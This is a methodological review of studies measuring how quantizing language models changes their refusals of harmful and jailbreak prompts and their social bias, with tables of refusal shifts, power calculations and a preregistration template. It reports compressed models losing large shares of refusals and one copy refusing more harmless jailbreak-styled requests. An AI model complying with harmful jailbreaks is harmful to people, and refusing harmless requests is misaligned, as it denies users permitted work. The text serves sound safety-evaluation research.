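Zhuang and colleagues used a planning value of 10% for benchmark answers, which would be too low for most of these comparisons. With 500 prompts, raising it to 18% increases the minimum detectable effect (MDE) from 4.0 to 5.3 points.

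With random sampling, the 4-bit copies' answers differed from the originals' only slightly more often than the originals' answers differed between runs. The difference was 0.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0 for Qwen2.5-3B, and both intervals include zero. Larsen tested uncompressed models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed and found that 18% to 28% of harmful prompts got a refusal in some runs but not in others. A report that compression "changed a fifth of the answers" is therefore hard to interpret without the same figure for two runs of the original model.

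### Six models with very large losses

Kadadekar tested six models from four families in up to nine formats. Seven of the eleven builds made with the 4-bit methods AWQ and GPTQ fell into a category called "hidden danger". In these builds, refusals dropped by 12 to 68 points while a measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of its baseline or improved. The other four builds also lost refusals.

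Banterhearts' unreviewed *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) gives figures for all eleven. Its sample sizes and losses match Kadadekar's, so it describes the same experiments and is not a replication. The first three columns of shifts below come from a program that recognized refusals by about 15 stock phrases, and the last comes from an AI judge. A negative number means fewer refusals.

| Model | AWQ | GPTQ | Q4_K_M, phrases | Q4_K_M, judge |
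|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −61.8 | −68.2 | −3.1 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −22.7 | −20.9 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −24.5 | −47.7 | −4.1 | −1.3 |
| phi-2 | not built | −55.5 | −3.6 | +2.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −15.9 | −12.3 | −1.3 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −14 | −19 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| Average | −27.8 | −37.3 | −3.5 | +0.3 |
| 95% interval | −52.0 to −3.5 | −61.3 to −13.2 | −7.4 to +0.5 | −1.2 to +1.9 |
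| MDE with this spread | 32 | 33 | 5.4 | 2.1 |

The six GPTQ shifts support a claim about the wider population of models. A paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.010, and a sign-flip test gives 0.031, the lowest value possible with six models. But the size of the average loss remains very uncertain, and the study detected the loss only because it was so large. If the true average had been a loss of 20 points with the same spread, a test on six models would have had about a 40% chance of detecting it.

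For AWQ, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.034. The sign-flip test gives 0.0625, the lowest value it can give with only five models. The results from the eleven builds are also not independent, since the models that lost most under AWQ tended to lose most under GPTQ, with a correlation of about 0.9 across the five models that had both.

The Q4_K_M results depend on the scoring method. Scoring replies by stock phrases gives an average fall of 3.5 points in the refusal rate (p = 0.07), while the judge's labels give an average rise of 0.3 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.5. That interval would establish equivalence within a 2-point margin if the evaluator had chosen the margin beforehand. However, the judge labelled nearly every reply from three of the original models as a refusal, so their rates had almost no room to rise.

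Matching stock phrases also exaggerated the GPTQ losses. For the four smaller models, the refusal rate fell by an average of 48 points under phrase matching and 31 under the judge. The GPTQ copy of phi-2 refused 3.2% of prompts by phrase matching and 41.9% by the judge, because many of its refusals no longer used the expected wording. Phrase matching also missed most of Mistral-7B's refusals before compression, giving a refusal rate of 23.6%, compared with 91.3% by the judge. Its phrase-matched rate could therefore fall by at most 23.6 points, so part of the difference between the models' shifts comes from the scoring method.

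Banterhearts reports a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 18.3 points for refusals, which would be too large to detect the smaller losses reliably. The formula for two separate lists of prompts gives about that figure with 115 to 120 prompts per version. But the refusal rates came from 220 prompts that both versions answered. With a disagreement rate of 18% between versions, a paired test of one model has an MDE of 8 points, well below the smallest GPTQ loss.

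The main doubt about these large losses is that the originals and the compressed copies ran in different software. The originals, which for the two 7B models were 8-bit copies, ran in Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer. The AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in Transformers, so their losses combine the effect of compression with any effect of changing programs. Banterhearts used the same prompts and templates in both programs, which makes a large artefact less likely, but running a 16-bit copy of each model in Transformers would have measured the effect of changing programs directly.

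### Nine to eleven models

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion, that standard compression is "usually safety-neutral". They tested nine models from six families at three levels of precision and six temperatures, and a panel of six AI judges assessed the resulting replies, about 322,000 in all. The 4-bit AWQ copies had the same or a lower attack success rate in seven of the nine models. The clearest deterioration was in SmolLM3-3B, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

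Seven out of nine is weak evidence. If each model were equally likely to get better or worse, a split at least that uneven would occur 18% of the time. The seven may include ties, which a sign test leaves out, because the count covers models that kept the same rate. One tie would make the split six to two and raise the p-value from 0.18 to 0.29, and two ties would make it five to two and raise the p-value to 0.45.

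The count is also weak evidence about the average. SmolLM3-3B's increase of 17.5 points adds 1.9 points to the average for nine models, so the other eight would have to improve by 2.2 points on average to cancel it. If those eight did not change, the average would be +1.9 with a standard error of 1.9, and the minimum detectable effect would be about 6 points. Most models could be unaffected while the average rose by more than an operator would accept. To call compression neutral, an evaluator would need an equivalence test with a stated margin, and probably more than nine models.

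Temperature mattered more than compression for some models in this study. At a temperature of 1.0, a measure of how often a model's decisions flip reached 53.0%, although average attack success often changed little. Compression and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects, so an evaluator could reasonably test compression at the temperature the model will run at, without testing every combination of format and temperature.

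*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) studies social bias instead of refusals in 50 quantized models, five compressed versions of each of ten originals. Six of the originals are Qwen models and three are Llama models. If the shifts in any two versions of the same original have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the 50 versions provide about as much information as 17 unrelated models. Similarity within the Qwen and Llama families would lower that number further.

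The study used 13 sets of questions and ran a separate significance test for each combination of version, question set and kind of bias. Before correction, 17.8% of these tests found a significant change, compared with the 5% expected by chance. After correction, 11.4% did. The significant changes went in both directions about equally often, with effect sizes centred on zero. Compression therefore changed bias in many individual cases but had no general tendency to increase or reduce it, which is the pattern expected when δ is small and τ is large.

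Many answers changed after compression even when the average stayed stable. In one set of conversations, 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the average. Changes also cancelled out between social groups. Biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 points in one 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B, while those about men rose by 18.6 points in a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B. These swings are large partly because they were picked as the largest among many groups and versions, but they are a good reason to name the groups that matter before the study starts. The AI model that labelled the free-text replies was also unreliable on two of the question sets, where only 40% to 55% of the changes it reported were real.

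Rounding to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the average bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the four 4-bit methods. This agrees with Kaya's null comparison, although the two studies measured different behaviour.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested a different kind of compression in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. It leaves the weights unchanged and compresses the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for the text it has already read. They gave 1,894 prompts to eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its ability to predict text hardly declined. Because this loss is relative, it would be 13.7 percentage points if the model had refused 90% of the prompts before compression, and 7.6 points if it had refused half.

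That many prompts are enough to detect a 2-point shift in one model if the disagreement rate is 10%. With eleven models, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) for the average shift is about 0.94 times the standard deviation of the shifts, or 6.6 points if they vary as much as in Kaya's free start. The variation may well be that large, because the number of bits at which refusals began to collapse differed by four between model families. At any one setting in that range, refusals would have collapsed in some families but not in others.

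A claim about models in general should rest on the number of original models tested, although it is a common temptation in this field to count each compressed build as a model. Testing many variants is still useful for comparing compression methods, because each original serves as its own control. Kaya cites an audit by Kharinaev and colleagues that covers 66 quantized variants and finds no method consistently safest.

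### Why the studies disagree

The studies would disagree somewhat even if they all used the same method. If the effect of compression varies across models with a standard deviation of 7 points, the average effects in two studies of three models each will typically differ by about 6 points. One study could easily report that compression makes models less safe and the other that it makes them safer. The studies also used different formats, prompts, software and scoring methods, and each can change the sign of the result.

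#### The particular rounding error

Kaya tested whether the size of the change to a model's weights is enough to make a 4-bit copy behave differently. Rounding shifts each weight slightly, and together these shifts are the copy's rounding error. Kaya added other errors of the same size to the original weights. Three of the resulting models used the real shifts in shuffled order, three used random numbers, and one used the real rounding error with its sign reversed.

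In the free start, the real error lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 10.3 points. Half the real error lowered it by 5.8 points, and twice the real error lowered it by 17.8. The six shuffled and random builds changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with an average of −1.1. The reversed error raised it by 3.7 points, which was not significant by itself. Qwen2.5-3B showed the same pattern in the forced start, but with opposite signs.

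The direction of a shift therefore seems to depend on the particular error, not just its size. The evidence is limited to two models, with six random draws for each. The three shuffled builds of Llama-3.2-3B averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, so part of the effect may not depend on the exact pattern of the error. But the six draws have a standard deviation of 5 points, so two equally large errors in the same model can easily lead to opposite conclusions.

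Ordinary compression formats differ in the same way, as the next table shows for the two cases in which Kaya found a shift.

| 4-bit format | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Default rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | build failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Q4_K_M had no significant effect in either case, which fits Kadadekar's finding that no Q4_K_M copy shifted by more than 3 points according to the judge. The agreement is encouraging, but the two studies tested only eight models between them, all with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Kaya found nothing that predicts which formats are safe. Neither the number of bits nor the loss in text-prediction ability ranked the formats correctly.

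An evaluator who makes one build per model cannot separate variation between builds from variation between models, and both become part of τ.

#### Prompts, software and scoring

The results conflict most clearly for Llama-3.2-3B under GPTQ. In Kadadekar's data, its refusal rate fell 20.9 points, and the judge confirmed a similar drop. But in Kaya's free start, the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often than the original. Noise cannot explain the conflict, since each result is well outside the other's margin of error.

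The prompts may explain part of the difference. Kadadekar combined 100 direct harmful requests with 120 jailbreak prompts, while Kaya used only jailbreak prompts in the free start. The same 4-bit copy can respond differently to different prompts. For example, Llama-3.2-3B lost 10.3 points of compliance in the free start and none in the forced start. The compression settings also differed, with one study rounding weights in groups of 128 and the other in groups of 64.

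The software is another possible cause. Kaya compared each llama.cpp copy with a 16-bit version running in llama.cpp, and checked that the study's two programs gave similar results at 16 bits. They differed by 2.5 points in one case and 0.8 in the other, and neither difference was significant. The AWQ and GPTQ results in Kadadekar's study have no such check. This matters because programs can format conversations slightly differently, and Hua and colleagues cite work showing that departing from a model's chat template, the standard layout of its conversations, can lead it to produce unsafe text even without compression.

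The scoring method can change the size of a measured effect without changing its direction. For Qwen2.5-3B in the forced start, the shift was +6.2 points when scored by the AI judge and +19.4 points when scored from Kaya's labels, with an interval from +6.0 to +33.4. The judge marked 21% of this model's replies as harmful, while Kaya marked 38%. Most of the disagreement was about replies that hit the 128-token limit just as the model began to comply. Kaya labeled these as harmful, and the judge usually did not.

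#### What each study counts

The studies' main results also measure different things. Prasad and Pal counted the models that got no worse, Kadadekar counted the builds that crossed a threshold, and Hua and colleagues counted significant changes and flipped answers. The same shifts could produce all three results. For example, if seven models improve by 1 point and two get worse by 15, most models are safer, two builds are dangerous, and the average compliance rate rises by 2.6 points.

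A fall in compliance is not always an improvement. Kaya gave the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, and it refused 5.7 percentage points more of them than the original did. The copy had become more sensitive to the style of the requests, with no sign that it was better at recognizing harm. Someone who tested it only on harmful prompts would have concluded that it was safer.

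Compression also changes some answers more easily than others. In the study by Hua and colleagues, it changed 10% to 20% of the answers a model had been most uncertain about, compared with less than 2% of the most confident ones on most question sets. A list of borderline prompts will therefore produce many changed labels and possibly a large shift, while a list of blatant ones may show almost no change in the same compressed model.

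### A preregistration template

Preregistration means writing down the design and analysis before seeing the results. It prevents the evaluator from choosing the average, format or test that gives the most striking result, but it cannot make a small study more powerful. The template below is filled in for an imaginary study of Q4_K_M.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Population claim about open chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters |
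| Models | 12 models from 12 families, picked by a written rule before anyone compresses them, with three reserves in a fixed order |
| Treatment | Q4_K_M copies made with one named version of llama.cpp and its default settings |
| Baseline | The 16-bit original in the same software, with the same chat template, system prompt and reply limit |
| Main outcome | Change in the share of harmful prompts refused, in percentage points, with equal weight for each model |
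| Prompts | 1,000 distinct harmful requests that were not in the pilot, the same for every model |
| Generation | Each model's recommended temperature, one reply per prompt, and a reply limit that few replies reach |
| Scoring | One AI judge for both versions, plus blind human labels for 25 changed and 25 unchanged pairs per model |
| Controls | A second run of each original, an 8-bit copy of each model, and one model altered to refuse less |
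| Planning values | Disagreement rate of 20%, τ of 3 points |
| MDE | 2.9 points for the average, or 5.5 points if τ is 6 |
| Main test | Two-sided paired t-test on the 12 shifts at the 5% level, with a sign-flip test as a check |
| Margin | Non-inferiority within 3 points, one-sided at the 5% level |
| Spread | Cochran's Q, a 95% prediction interval and a plot of all 12 shifts |
| Secondary tests | An exact McNemar test for each model with Holm's correction, and refusals of harmless prompts |
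| Exclusions | Only copies that fail a fixed test on harmless text, which the evaluator runs before looking at refusals |
| Changes to the plan | A dated note with the reason, published with the results |

With these planning values, the study has about a 90% chance of showing non-inferiority if the average does not change. The second MDE is included because evidence about τ is limited. The judge's Q4_K_M results suggest that τ is below 3 points, but testing a format whose effects vary as much as those of default rounding in Kaya's free start would require several times as many models. An evaluator who can test only three or four models should change the first line of the template to a fixed-set claim and recalculate the MDE.

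The rule for exclusions matters because compression sometimes fails, as it did for Kaya's GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B. Without a rule, an evaluator could call a copy that lost 60 points "broken" and drop it, but keep one that lost 20. The template's test uses only harmless text, so the decision to exclude a copy cannot depend on the result under study. The report should still list every failed copy, since users might download one.

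The plan also needs to specify what happens if the judge performs badly. Kaya had set a minimum level of agreement between the judge and the human labels, and agreement fell below it for two of the three models. The human labels then rightly took priority for the forced start, but Kaya did not label the 100 further pairs that the plan required in this case. The study discloses this, so readers can take it into account. For 12 models, the template already requires 600 pairs of replies, so the evaluator should arrange time for the extra labelling before the study begins.

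Finally, the plan should be stored where the evaluator cannot edit it without being noticed. Kaya kept dated versions in a private repository and offers the history on request, which is better than no record but requires readers to trust that history. A public registry dates the plan independently and keeps a record of studies that found nothing and never became papers. Without that record, a collection of published shifts will overstate how much compression changes models, and any planning value for τ taken from it will be wrong.
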